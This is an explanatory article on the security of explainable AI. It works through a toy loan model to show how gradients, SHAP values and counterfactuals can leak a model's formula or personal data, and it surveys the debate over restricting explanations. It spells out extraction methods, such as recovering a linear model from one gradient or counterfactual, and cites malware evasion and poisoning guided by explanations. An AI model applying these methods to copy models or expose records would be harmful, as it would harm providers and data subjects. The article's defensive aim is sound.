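# Confidentiality, integrity and availability requirements for explainable AI systems

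## How explanation systems work and what the three security properties mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that gives people reasons for a model's outputs. A conventional model takes an input, such as a loan application or a medical scan, and returns a prediction. An explainable system also returns an explanation, which is any output from which a recipient can learn why the model produced that result. It may be a score for each input feature, a heat map over an image, a nearby input that would have led to a different decision, or a passage of written reasoning. Developers use explanations to find bugs, and people affected by a decision use them to understand or contest it. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of attacks in this field by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, lists the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and its AI Act among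 the reasons organisations adopt explanation methods.

An explanation contains information about a model and its input, which is often a person's record. The system's operator has to decide who may see explanations, how to keep them correct and how to deliver them on time. Information security practitioners have long grouped such duties under confidentiality, integrity and availability, which they call the CIA triad.

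### The three properties

Under the U.S. Code, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, including those that protect personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and includes authenticity (the information comes from its stated source) and nonrepudiation (the source cannot later deny having issued it). Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a federal risk standard, defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information.

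A bank might send an applicant a letter explaining why its AI system refused a loan. Confidentiality requires that the letter reach only the applicant and others with permission to read it. Integrity requires that the letter give the reasons the system computed, and that the bank be unable to disown them later. Availability requires that the letter arrive while the applicant can still do something about the refusal.

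Research on attacks against machine learning uses these headings more broadly. In the taxonomy of such attacks by the U.S. standards agency NIST (2025), an attacker violates integrity by deliberately making a model misperform and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Integrity in this sense covers a model's behaviour as well as its stored data. NIST also notes that researchers in this area tend to say "privacy" where security engineers would say "confidentiality", and that they apply the word to secrets about the model, such as its weights, as well as to data about people.

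*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) divides the confidentiality of an AI system into the privacy of its training data and the privacy of data that users supply while the model is running. Explanations can expose either. The paper also separates security, which concerns a malicious party, from safety, which concerns harm that arises without one. An applicant who acts on a misleading explanation loses out whether someone forged it or it was just a poor approximation.

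### A loan model to work with

A small example makes it possible to check every explanation by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.6 · income − 0.8 · debt + 0.2 · years employed − 1.0

and approves anyone whose score is 0 or above. The average applicant has an income of 4, a debt of 2 and 5 years in work, in short (4, 2, 5), and scores 2.4 − 1.6 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.8. An applicant at (3, 3, 5) scores 1.8 − 2.4 + 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the lender refuses her.

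An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its decision steps, as with a small decision tree. Large neural networks and collections of hundreds of trees are too complex for this, so their operators use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure, called the explainer, computes after the model has been trained. Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model as a whole.

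In symbols, the explanation for an input x is

e(x) = φ(f, x; R),

where f is the model, φ is the explainer, and R is whatever else the explainer uses, such as reference data, the model's gradients or a program that generates counterfactuals. The notation comes from Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, a preprint that compares 25 studies of attacks using explanations. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review paper in computer security.) It is easy to overlook R, but a lender who changes it can change the explanation without touching the model or the application.

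### Four kinds of explanation

A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when each input feature changes slightly. For a neural network, it is computed by backpropagation, which is also used in training, so the explainer needs access to the model's internals. For an image, the gradient has a value for every pixel, and plotting those values produces a saliency map, a heat map of where the prediction is most sensitive. Variants such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average gradients over many versions of the input to get a more stable result. In the loan model, the gradient equals the model's weights, (0.6, −0.8, 0.2), for every applicant, so each extra unit of debt lowers the score by 0.8 points.

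LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and colleagues proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs only the model's outputs. It generates inputs near x, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the outputs, giving more weight to inputs closer to x. Formally, it picks the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how much g differs from f on the samples, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Limited to two features on the loan model, LIME would normally keep income and debt, with coefficients near 0.6 and −0.8. Because the nearby inputs are sampled randomly, repeated runs on a more complicated model can give different explanations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as one reason to doubt a LIME result.

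SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint payoff among players. The value for feature i is

sᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

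where F is the set of all features and v(S) is the average score when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest come from reference data. Put less formally, the explainer fills in the applicant's features one at a time, records how far the score moves at each step, and averages over every possible order. For the refused applicant the count starts at 0.8. An income of 3 in place of 4 takes the score down to 0.2, a change of −0.6. A debt of 3 in place of 2 takes it to −0.6, a change of −0.8. Her 5 years in work match the average and change nothing. The loan formula contains no interactions between features, so any other order gives the same SHAP values: −0.6, −0.8 and 0.

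Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature scores in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent feature must score zero (missingness), and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). Exact values take a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose approximations rely on assumptions, including that features are independent of one another. Kernel SHAP, the best-known approximation, estimates the values with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

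SHAP also shows how R can change an explanation. Suppose the lender uses only its approved customers as reference data, and they average (5, 1, 5), with a score of 2.2. The refused applicant's values become −1.2, −1.6 and 0. Her application, her score and the model have not changed, but each of her shortcomings now looks twice as large.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using these explanations to help people understand automated decisions, contest them or get better ones in future. The explainer searches for an input close to x that has the opposite outcome. If the refused applicant lowers her debt to 2.25, her score becomes 1.8 − 1.8 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 and the lender approves. An income of 4 would also be enough, as would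 8 years in work. Which of these she is told about depends on how the lender measures distance and which features it lets the search change, both of which are part of R. A counterfactual contains no weights, but it reveals a point on or near the boundary between approval and refusal.

### The explanation as asset and the explanation as attack tool

Researchers apply the triad to explainable AI in two ways. Some treat the explanation as an asset that an attacker may steal, falsify or block. Others treat it as a tool that an attacker, often with permission to read it, can use to harm the model or the people in its data.

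*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review based on 75 studies, classifies attacks that use explanations as a tool by the security property they threaten. A confidentiality attack uses explanations to expose the model's structure or its training data. An integrity attack uses them to learn how to force a chosen output, and an availability attack uses them to learn how to keep legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs. The review covers attacks that alter the explanations themselves separately, under verification and robustness. Pachl and colleagues make the same distinction, calling attacks that target explanations "attacks on XAI" and attacks that use them "XAI-enhanced attacks". *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, instead divides security into confidentiality and adversarial attacks, and discusses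 manipulated explanations and attacks on the model together under the latter. A vendor's claim that its explanations "preserve integrity" could therefore mean that the explanations resist tampering or that they don't help attackers manipulate the model, and these require different work.

Confidentiality is breached if a clerk emails the refused applicant's SHAP report to a stranger. If the stranger knows the loan formula and the average applicant, he can work backwards from the report to her whole application. An income value of −0.6 means an income one unit below 4, a debt value of −0.8 means a debt one unit above 2, and a zero means 5 years in work. To protect the report as an asset, the lender must control who can read it. Access control does not stop a competitor who files invented applications, receives the explanations that every applicant receives, and works out the formula from them,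 because the lender authorised each of those disclosures. To protect against the competitor, the lender has to limit what an explanation contains or how many explanations one caller can collect.

Pachl and colleagues describe an integrity attack on a CT scan. The attacker changes the image so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, and the radiologist may then choose the wrong place for a biopsy. Here the explanation needs protection from alteration and faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects how the model actually reached its output. The review by Nadeem and colleagues includes a different kind of attack, by Demetrio and colleagues, who ran Integrated Gradients on a malware detector to see which fields of a program file counted most. They then changed a few bytes in the header so that the detector let the malware through. This attack worked because the explanation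 was informative, not because anyone had falsified it. The requirement therefore falls on the detector, whose predictions should hold up against someone who knows which features count. More faithful explanations would help the radiologist but could well help the malware author too.

Availability likewise covers both access to explanations and the harm attackers can do with them. The refused applicant needs her reasons before the deadline for an appeal, so the lender needs an explainer with enough capacity. An attacker might exhaust that capacity with queries alone. NIST describes energy-latency attacks, a type of availability attack that requires only query access to a model, and a single request for SHAP values can make the server evaluate the model many times. Attackers can also use explanations to damage the model itself. In work reviewed by Nadeem and colleagues, Kuppa and Le-Khac used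 counterfactuals to find the features with the greatest influence on a malware classifier, then crafted training samples to poison it. If a poisoned classifier errs so often that it is useless, *Explainable AI (XAI)* would count that as a loss of availability even if the server still answers every request, though this use of the word is open to dispute. The safeguard against poisoning is clean training data. Switching off the explainer would also hamper the attacker, but it would leave the applicant without an explanation.

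### The parties

Several people may have a hand in one explanation, and security requirements attach to each of them differently:

- the caller, who sends the request and receives the answer
- the person described, whose record the explanation concerns
- the provider, who runs the model and the explainer and decides what to release
- the auditor, who checks the provider and usually sees more than a customer does
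- the attacker, who may be any of the others or an outsider

When the refused applicant uses the lender's website, she is both the caller and the person described. If a branch employee looks up her case, he is the caller and she is still the person described. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana et al., 2025) gives the example of an online loan system in which an AI developer and a quality engineer read an explanation while troubleshooting a reported error. Both see a customer's data, though neither is a customer. The explanation channel includes every route by which an explanation reaches someone, whether a screen, a report, a stored file or a released model.

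The provider can also be under suspicion. Nadeem and colleagues describe fairwashing, in which a company issues explanations that make an unfair model look fair. An auditor who relies on the provider's own explainer has little defence against this.

Attackers who read explanations mostly pursue one of three goals, and Oksuz and colleagues group their 25 studies by goal. Thirteen cover model extraction, which means building a copy of a model from its answers. Nine cover membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Four cover model inversion, which means reconstructing all or part of a private record. One study counts under both extraction and membership inference. Extraction mainly harms the provider. Membership inference harms people whose records trained the model, such as past borrowers who have no part in the current transaction. Inversion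 can expose those people or the person the explanation describes.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues also ask how the attacker came by the explanation. They find five paths.

The most direct way for an attacker to get an explanation is to query the provider's system, which returns one for that query as it does for any customer. Most of the studies assume this path, and the provider can at least control the explanation at the point of release.

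The attacker can also derive the explanation without the provider's help. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs, so anyone who can query the model can run them. For the loan model, the attacker can calculate the explanation by hand. Suppose the lender discloses only scores. The attacker submits (3, 3, 5), (4, 3, 5), (3, 4, 5) and (3, 3, 6), and gets back −0.6, 0, −1.4 and −0.4. Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives the gradient, (0.6, −0.8, 0.2), so disabling the explanation feature would not protect the lender against this attacker.

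Another person's report may leak after the provider produces it for a legitimate reader. Someone may share it, as with the emailed SHAP report above, intercept it or steal it from storage. In an attack by Luo and colleagues that Oksuz and colleagues analyse, the attacker first queries the service with his own inputs to learn how explanations relate to inputs, then applies this knowledge to a stolen report. The person described need not have been in the training data, so measures that stop a model from memorising its training records do not address the leak.

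Some explanations measure how strongly each training record influenced a prediction, and computing them usually requires access to the model and its training process. Developers have this privileged access, and an auditor might get it. Attacks that rely on it can be strong, but they don't show much about what an outsider could do through a public interface, so Oksuz and colleagues treat them separately.

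Finally, a provider may release a global model. This is usually a surrogate, such as a small decision tree that imitates the full model's behaviour across all inputs. Once people have downloaded it, the provider cannot take it back or limit how many times they query it.

### Why hidden parameters do not make an interface safe

Security researchers often call a system "black-box" when outsiders can query it but cannot see its parameters, and "white-box" when they can see everything. Oksuz and colleagues object that the "black-box" label conflates what the attacker knows about the model with what the interface returns. The label covers both a service that returns only "approve" or "refuse" and one that returns a full gradient with every decision, so a black-box service may not keep its model secret.

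Suppose the lender in the loan example keeps its formula secret but returns the gradient with each score. An attacker submits the application (3, 3, 5) and receives a score of −0.6 and a gradient of (0.6, −0.8, 0.2). The gradient gives him the model's three weights. He multiplies them by his inputs, gets 1.8 − 2.4 + 1.0 = 0.4, and subtracts this from the score to find the constant, −1.0. He now has the entire formula from a single query, without access to the file that holds it. Larger networks take more work to copy, but in some experiments on copying models, gradients sharply reduced the number of queries needed.

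Oksuz and colleagues would replace the two labels with a six-part description: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, other data and query budget, the form of the predictions, and how the attacker gets explanations. They add that an evaluation should name the caller, the person described and the attacker, because a test that gives one person all three roles may miss the boundary that needs defending.

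### Marginal leakage

A successful attack on an explainable system does not prove that the explanations were to blame. Predictions leak information as well. The quantity of interest is marginal leakage, what an attacker gains from explanations beyond what predictions alone would give, with all else held fixed. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

M measures the success of the attack A, o is the predictions, e is the explanations, K is the attacker's background knowledge and Q is the number of queries. In an extraction attack, M might be how often the copy agrees with the original. In membership inference, it might be the share of true members that the attacker identifies at a fixed false-alarm rate. If lower values are better for the attacker, as with reconstruction error, we reverse the sign.

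The loan model illustrates the formula. Suppose the attacker knows that the model is linear with three features, and the service returns scores. With one query, an attacker who also gets the gradient recovers the model completely, while one who gets only the score has a single equation in four unknowns, so marginal leakage is large. With four queries, both attackers recover the model, and marginal leakage is zero. If the service returned only approvals and refusals, an attacker without explanations would have to search for the boundary by trial and error, and the gradient would remain an advantage over more queries. The same explanation can therefore add a large leak or none, depending on what else the service discloses and how many queries it permits.

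Many published experiments do not isolate this quantity. Oksuz and colleagues give the example of a membership attack by Liu and colleagues, which combined explanations with a new way of querying the model repeatedly. When Liu and colleagues removed the explanations but kept a comparable querying strategy, the attack still did much better than older ones, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement. Attacks with the same query budget Q may also take very different amounts of information from the model, because one request for SHAP values can trigger many evaluations on the server and one gradient can contain thousands of numbers.

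## Three views on how far explanations should be given out

The lender in the loan example can answer the refused applicant in three ways. It can tell her only the decision, send her SHAP values and try to limit the harm from their misuse, or show her the formula itself instead of computing an explanation after the fact. Researchers have argued for versions of all three policies, and they disagree in large part because they distrust different parties.

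### Restricting explanations

The commercial argument for limiting explanations is that they can give away knowledge a firm may have spent years of research developing. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in a 2019 survey of explainable AI, count this knowledge among the things a firm may need to keep confidential. A firm that charges for each prediction has little left to sell once customers can work out the predictions themselves. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against secrecy but accepts that this is a real obstacle and sees no way around it except through policy. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that U.S. courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if they saw it, but publishing the calculation would give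 away a trade secret.

The security argument is that explanations can help attackers. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, starts from the hypothesis that mandatory explainability opens a new channel between models and adversaries. The EU's AI Act treats energy networks as high-risk, so their operators install explanation tools to satisfy auditors. The explanations then reach outside auditors and the contractors who assemble the system. Groups that attack the energy sector are persistent, well funded and often backed by states, so an operator should assume they will use any information that gets out. An attacker who sees the explanations has less to guess, because he can try a change, read the explanation and adjust the next attempt. After testing such attacks on several grid systems, Sánchez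 Collado calls for explanations designed with attackers in mind but does not recommend secrecy, although his premise supports restriction more strongly than this conclusion does.

Nadeem and colleagues describe a difficulty that also supports restriction. Security analysts and attackers read explanations in much the same way and differ only in what they intend to do next, so it is hard to help one without helping the other. Protecting privacy would solve only part of the problem, because an explanation that reveals nothing about the training data can still show a malware author which features to change. In 2022 the review found almost no research on explanations that both preserve privacy and withstand this kind of use.

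Some decisions need no explanation. *Explainable AI (XAI)* names two cases, one where a wrong result does no serious harm and one where people have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that they can trust the system without an explanation. Its examples are advertising and sorting mail by postal code. Explaining every decision would also make systems slower and more expensive. An advocate of restriction can therefore propose giving explanations only where the stakes are high. A loan refusal would probably qualify, since the same survey uses a rejected loan application to illustrate why people are owed reasons.

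### Releasing explanations and protecting them

An explanation lets the refused applicant check whether the lender broke the law, dispute the decision, or find out what to change before she applies again. Developers and security staff need explanations too. Nadeem and colleagues trained a detector of malicious network traffic that looked accurate, then used SHAP to see what it relied on and found a fault that the accuracy figures had not shown. One of the main features was the time at which the traffic started, which happened to separate attacks from normal traffic in the recorded data but would not do so on a live network.

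Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, describe a more ambitious hope, that explanations could expose attacks on the model itself. These include adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to force a wrong output, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. If a heat map for a traffic sign highlighted a small sticker in the corner, an engineer would have good reason to look for a trigger. Noppel and Wressnegger say this would require explainers that nobody can mislead, and that current explainers fall short. They still call the possibility a "turning point in adversarial machine learning", and they want researchers to work out what guarantees an explainer can offer. On this reasoning, the weaknesses of today's explainers are a reason to repair them, because defenders who abandon them lose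 a possible way to detect attacks.

*Explainable Security* (Viganò and Magazzeni, 2018) makes the earliest general proposal for handling the risk. It covers the security of all kinds of computer systems, including AI models. Viganò and Magazzeni want security researchers to settle six questions about explanations, the "Six Ws": who, what, where, when, why and how.

"Who" covers designers, users, analysts, defenders and attackers, any of whom may need an explanation or have to give one. "What" depends on the recipient. Someone who unlocks a phone with her face needs to know that the passcode still works as a fallback, so a guessable passcode undoes the protection. An analyst testing the same phone needs its specification or code. "When" covers a system's life from design to retirement. "Why" covers trust, usability and accountability. "How" covers the choice among plain language, diagrams,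 formal proofs and games.

Viganò and Magazzeni's most concrete suggestions concern where to put explanations. Users scroll past explanations buried in a privacy policy. They may never find an explanation on a separate web page, or may not trust it if they do. An expert system could answer questions on demand. Viganò and Magazzeni prefer to attach the explanation to the system itself, possibly with a digital signature. They take the idea from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. In the loan example, each decision would come with a signed statement of reasons, so that the applicant could tell if someone had altered the statement on the way.

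Viganò and Magazzeni also see that explanations can leak information. They discuss a database that shows a user why it rejected her query and which permissions she would need. In a general security system, the same kind of information could help an intruder. For example, a login page that distinguishes "no such user" from "wrong password" confirms who has an account. They would therefore withhold some details, but concede that people may ignore an incomplete explanation or that it may not serve its purpose. They leave the right balance as an open problem.

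Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found that no type of explanation was unsafe in every setting and no defence worked in every setting. The risk depended on what the explanation contained, how the attacker got it, what the attacker wanted and what the attacker already knew. They conclude that explanation privacy is an end-to-end disclosure problem. The lender should trace each explanation from the moment it is computed to every place it may end up, and choose a control for each path. A limit on queries slows down a competitor who files invented applications, but it doesn't protect an applicant whose report is stolen from a mailbox. Encryption and access control would help there. None of these controls helps once the lender has published a global surrogate model.

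These controls have drawbacks. One possible control is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation releases. A provider can apply it to the model or directly to the explanations. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off among resistance to privacy attacks, model accuracy and explanation quality.

### Replacing post-hoc explanations

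Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misleads in the other 10%, and the recipient can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may not reveal how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could imitate the scores well while misdescribing how COMPAS calculates them. Other explanations leave out so much that they explain nothing. Rudin shows two heat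 maps of one photograph that look nearly the same, although one marks the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a flute.

The argument from logic applies best to explanations that imitate a whole model. A gradient can describe exactly how a neural network responds to small changes around one input, without approximating the network elsewhere. Such an explanation is incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being false, but an applicant who mistakes it for a complete explanation may be no better off than with a false one.

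Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start. She disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income and debt. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

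She suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. She acknowledges that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that a rule applied too broadly could stop companies from doing useful work.

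Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, base their argument on incentives. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, such as a loan refusal, where the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposed interests. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, and the bank would prefer a decision that no one can challenge. People sometimes trust explanations from those with different interests, but mostly over a long relationship in which a false explanation would damage the giver's reputation, whereas a refused applicant may deal with the bank only once.

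Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its output, so a bank can influence the explanation through its choice of explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference data. On a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. A bank could give whichever one it prefers without lying.

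In the loan model, changing the reference data doubled the refused applicant's SHAP values. It can also reduce a value to zero. Measured against the average applicant, debt was her largest shortcoming, at −0.8. If the lender instead uses its mortgage customers as reference data, and they average (6, 3, 5) with an average score of 1.2, her values become −1.8 for income and 0 for both debt and years in work. Both sets of values are correct, but the second attributes none of her refusal to debt, even though cutting it from 3 to 2.25 would get her approved.

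Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outside examiner could police such choices. They argue that she cannot check whether explanations are related to decisions unless she can query the model. Once she can, she does not need the explanations, because she can submit her own test cases and measure directly whether the model treats groups differently. Access to the source code and training data would let her rule out crude manipulation, but it would not tell her which of several reasonable explanations is correct. If a society will not allow the bank any discretion, they say, it has to forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

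Nadeem and colleagues give similar advice based on security practice. They recommend interpretable models where possible, and otherwise an explanation shown to be equivalent to the model.

### What each side holds against the others

The main practical objection to restricting explanations is that attackers may not need the provider's. Oksuz and colleagues note that an attacker can often compute explanations from the model's predictions, as the attacker on the loan model did with four queries. Withholding explanations then does the most harm to the applicant, who lacks the skills to do this. Rudin adds that secrecy lets a company profit from a model without being responsible for its errors, so a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistyped entry while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

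She also doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people gaming a system. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, an applicant who raises it, for example by paying off debt, has become a better borrower. This argument fails for malware detection, because a malware author can change a few bytes in a program's header without making the program less harmful. The case for restricting explanations is therefore much stronger for malware detectors and similar defences.

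Protected release faces objections from both sides. Advocates of restriction can say that access controls cannot distinguish a competitor with an ordinary customer account from any other customer. Bordt and colleagues' argument implies a deeper problem, that most controls protect an explanation from everyone except its author. The lender could sign the letter in which debt plays no part, and the signature would prove that the letter came from the lender and that no one had changed it since, but the applicant would still be misled.

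A firm can object to Rudin's position on the grounds that competitors could copy a published interpretable model without having to steal it. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. A model can also be interpretable without being public, as COMPAS would be if Rudin has read its documentation correctly, so choosing a simple model does not determine who can see it.

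Accuracy is a harder problem for her. In the traffic experiment by Nadeem and colleagues, a small decision tree scored 83.6% and a more complex model 86.4%, where guessing would score 50%. After they removed the two misleading features, the complex model fell to 74.4% and the tree to 58.1%. This was a tutorial, and a specialist might have built a better tree, but a defender choosing between these two models would not pick the tree.

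Bordt and colleagues' alternative also leaves a gap. An examiner's test can show that a bank treats women worse than men, but a woman the bank has refused cannot learn from it what to change. Bordt and colleagues also expect interpretable models to hold up better between hostile parties, but this is uncertain, and they knew of no research on the question. Nadeem and colleagues cite work in which small changes to an input mislead interpretable models too, but that work concerns an attacker who alters inputs, not a provider who shapes its own explanations.

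### Where the views can be combined

These positions conflict less once it is clear who receives the explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations among people who share a goal, so a security team could use them to look for backdoors and withhold them from outsiders, which would also satisfy an advocate of restriction. The lender could let its developers see everything, give an examiner direct access to the model under a duty of confidentiality, and send the applicant a signed counterfactual that she can act on. If it also replaced a complex model with the simple formula, its explanations could be exact. It would still need to limit what it discloses, because one score with its gradient reveals the whole formula.

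Nadeem and colleagues regard interpretable models and post-hoc explanations as complementary. A developer can use a complex model as a benchmark, and use explanations of it as hints about which features a simpler model should include. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, favour hybrids that build rules from human experts into a neural network during training. A lender could use such a rule to require that more debt never raises a credit score. The applicant would then have one reliable fact about the model without seeing its weights. Garouani and colleagues report that most implementations are still proofs of concept.

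No combination satisfies everyone when the parties have opposed interests and only a complex model is accurate enough. The choice then depends on five questions:

- How much do explanations add to what predictions already leak? If they add little, restriction protects little. If they make copying a model or exposing a person's data much cheaper, the provider needs tight limits on release.
- Can a provider keep explanations unaltered? The hope of using them to detect attacks depends on this, and so does any promise to deliver them safely.
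- Can recipients check what they receive? A reliable check that does not require access to the whole model would answer much of Bordt and colleagues' case.
- Does withholding explanations stop attackers? It will not stop those who can compute good enough explanations of their own, and it may also deprive defenders of a tool.
- What counts as an available explanation? A provider that sends every applicant a prompt but useless letter has met the requirement if delivery is enough, and has failed it if she must be able to act on what she reads.

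## How much explanations help someone copy a model

A competitor can copy the lender's model without seeing any explanations, since four queries were enough when the service returned scores. Explanations can reduce the number of queries the competitor needs or bring the copy closer to the original. The size of this reduction matters to the provider because few people will bother to copy a model if it takes millions of queries.

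The attacker's purpose determines what counts as a good copy. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to sell the same service without developing it, so the copy must be accurate but need not repeat the original's mistakes. An attacker on reconnaissance is preparing another attack, such as a search for inputs that fool the model, and needs a copy that agrees with the original even where the original is wrong. Researchers measure this agreement, called fidelity, as the share of test cases on which the two models give the same answer. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input.

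### What one explanation gives away about the loan model

If the lender returns a gradient with each score, a single query reveals the whole formula, as the earlier calculation showed. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that this is true of every linear model, however many features it has, because its gradient is its list of weights.

A lender that answers only yes or no, and explains refusals with counterfactuals, seems to disclose much less. Suppose it tells the refused applicant at (3, 3, 5) the nearest point at which it would approve her, measured in a straight line. That point is about (3.35, 2.54, 5.12), a move of (0.35, −0.46, 0.12). The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and in a linear model this is also the direction of the weights. The move is therefore in the proportion 3 : −4 : 1, just like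 the weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0.2. Since the new point lies on the boundary, it also fixes the constant. An attacker can conclude that the lender approves anyone for whom

3 · income − 4 · debt + years employed ≥ 5.

He does not know the scores, but he can now predict every decision.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary of any linear classifier when the provider uses straight-line distance. The result extends to logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. Otto and colleagues note that banking rules tend to favour such models because people can interpret them, so the finding applies to real lenders.

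If the lender measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the nearest counterfactual for this applicant changes only her debt, from 3 to 2.25, because debt has the largest weight. The attacker learns one point on the boundary and which feature counts most, but not the other weights. Otto and colleagues show that an attacker can still recover a model with p features from p + 1 counterfactuals, which means four for the loan model and 24 for a model with 23 features. They also consider robust counterfactuals, which lie past the boundary so that a small change in the applicant's circumstances does not undo the approval. These roughly double the number of queries needed, provided the attacker knows the safety margin.

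These proofs assume exact answers and features that can take any value. Rounding is enough to spoil the single-query attack. If the lender rounds the move to (0.3, −0.5, 0.1), the applicant who follows it scores exactly 0 and gets her loan, but the attacker would conclude that debt counts five times as much as years in work, when it counts four times as much. He could correct this with more queries. He could also do without counterfactuals, since Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that yes-or-no answers are enough to approximate a linear classifier, and that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Counterfactuals therefore reduce the number of queries needed to copy a linear model, but withholding them does not prevent copying.

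An attacker who cannot choose his own queries can also learn from decisions that other people share. If a linear model refuses two applicants, it must refuse everyone whose record lies on the line between them. A counterfactual reveals more, because the model must also refuse everyone who is closer to the refused applicant than her counterfactual is. Otto and colleagues give a fast test for whether a set of answers already determines the decision for a new applicant. Someone who has never used the service could therefore learn a good deal about the model from a collection of refusal letters.

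### Copying neural networks from gradients

A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so a single gradient does not expose all the weights. Milli and colleagues analysed a network with one layer of h hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and behaves like a linear model inside each one, so a gradient describes the network across a whole region, while a prediction describes it at one point.

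"Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations" proves that an attacker can, with high probability, recover a functionally equivalent copy of a network with one hidden layer of h units, using on the order of h log h gradient queries. The proof assumes that no hidden unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights. The number of queries does not depend on how many inputs the network has, even though each extra input adds h weights.

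Returning gradients reduces the number of queries an attacker needs because each response contains more numbers. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. If the service returns one score per query, the attacker needs about 78,500 queries to determine them all. A score with its gradient contains 785 numbers, so 100 queries could in principle be enough, and the number of queries in the theorem is within a logarithmic factor of this minimum. The attacker collects a similar quantity of numbers either way, but the number of queries matters if the provider charges for each one or limits how many a customer can make.

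Milli and colleagues then tested larger networks on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They trained some copies to match only the original's predictions and others to match its gradients as well.

| Model copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST, to 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
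| The same type of convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

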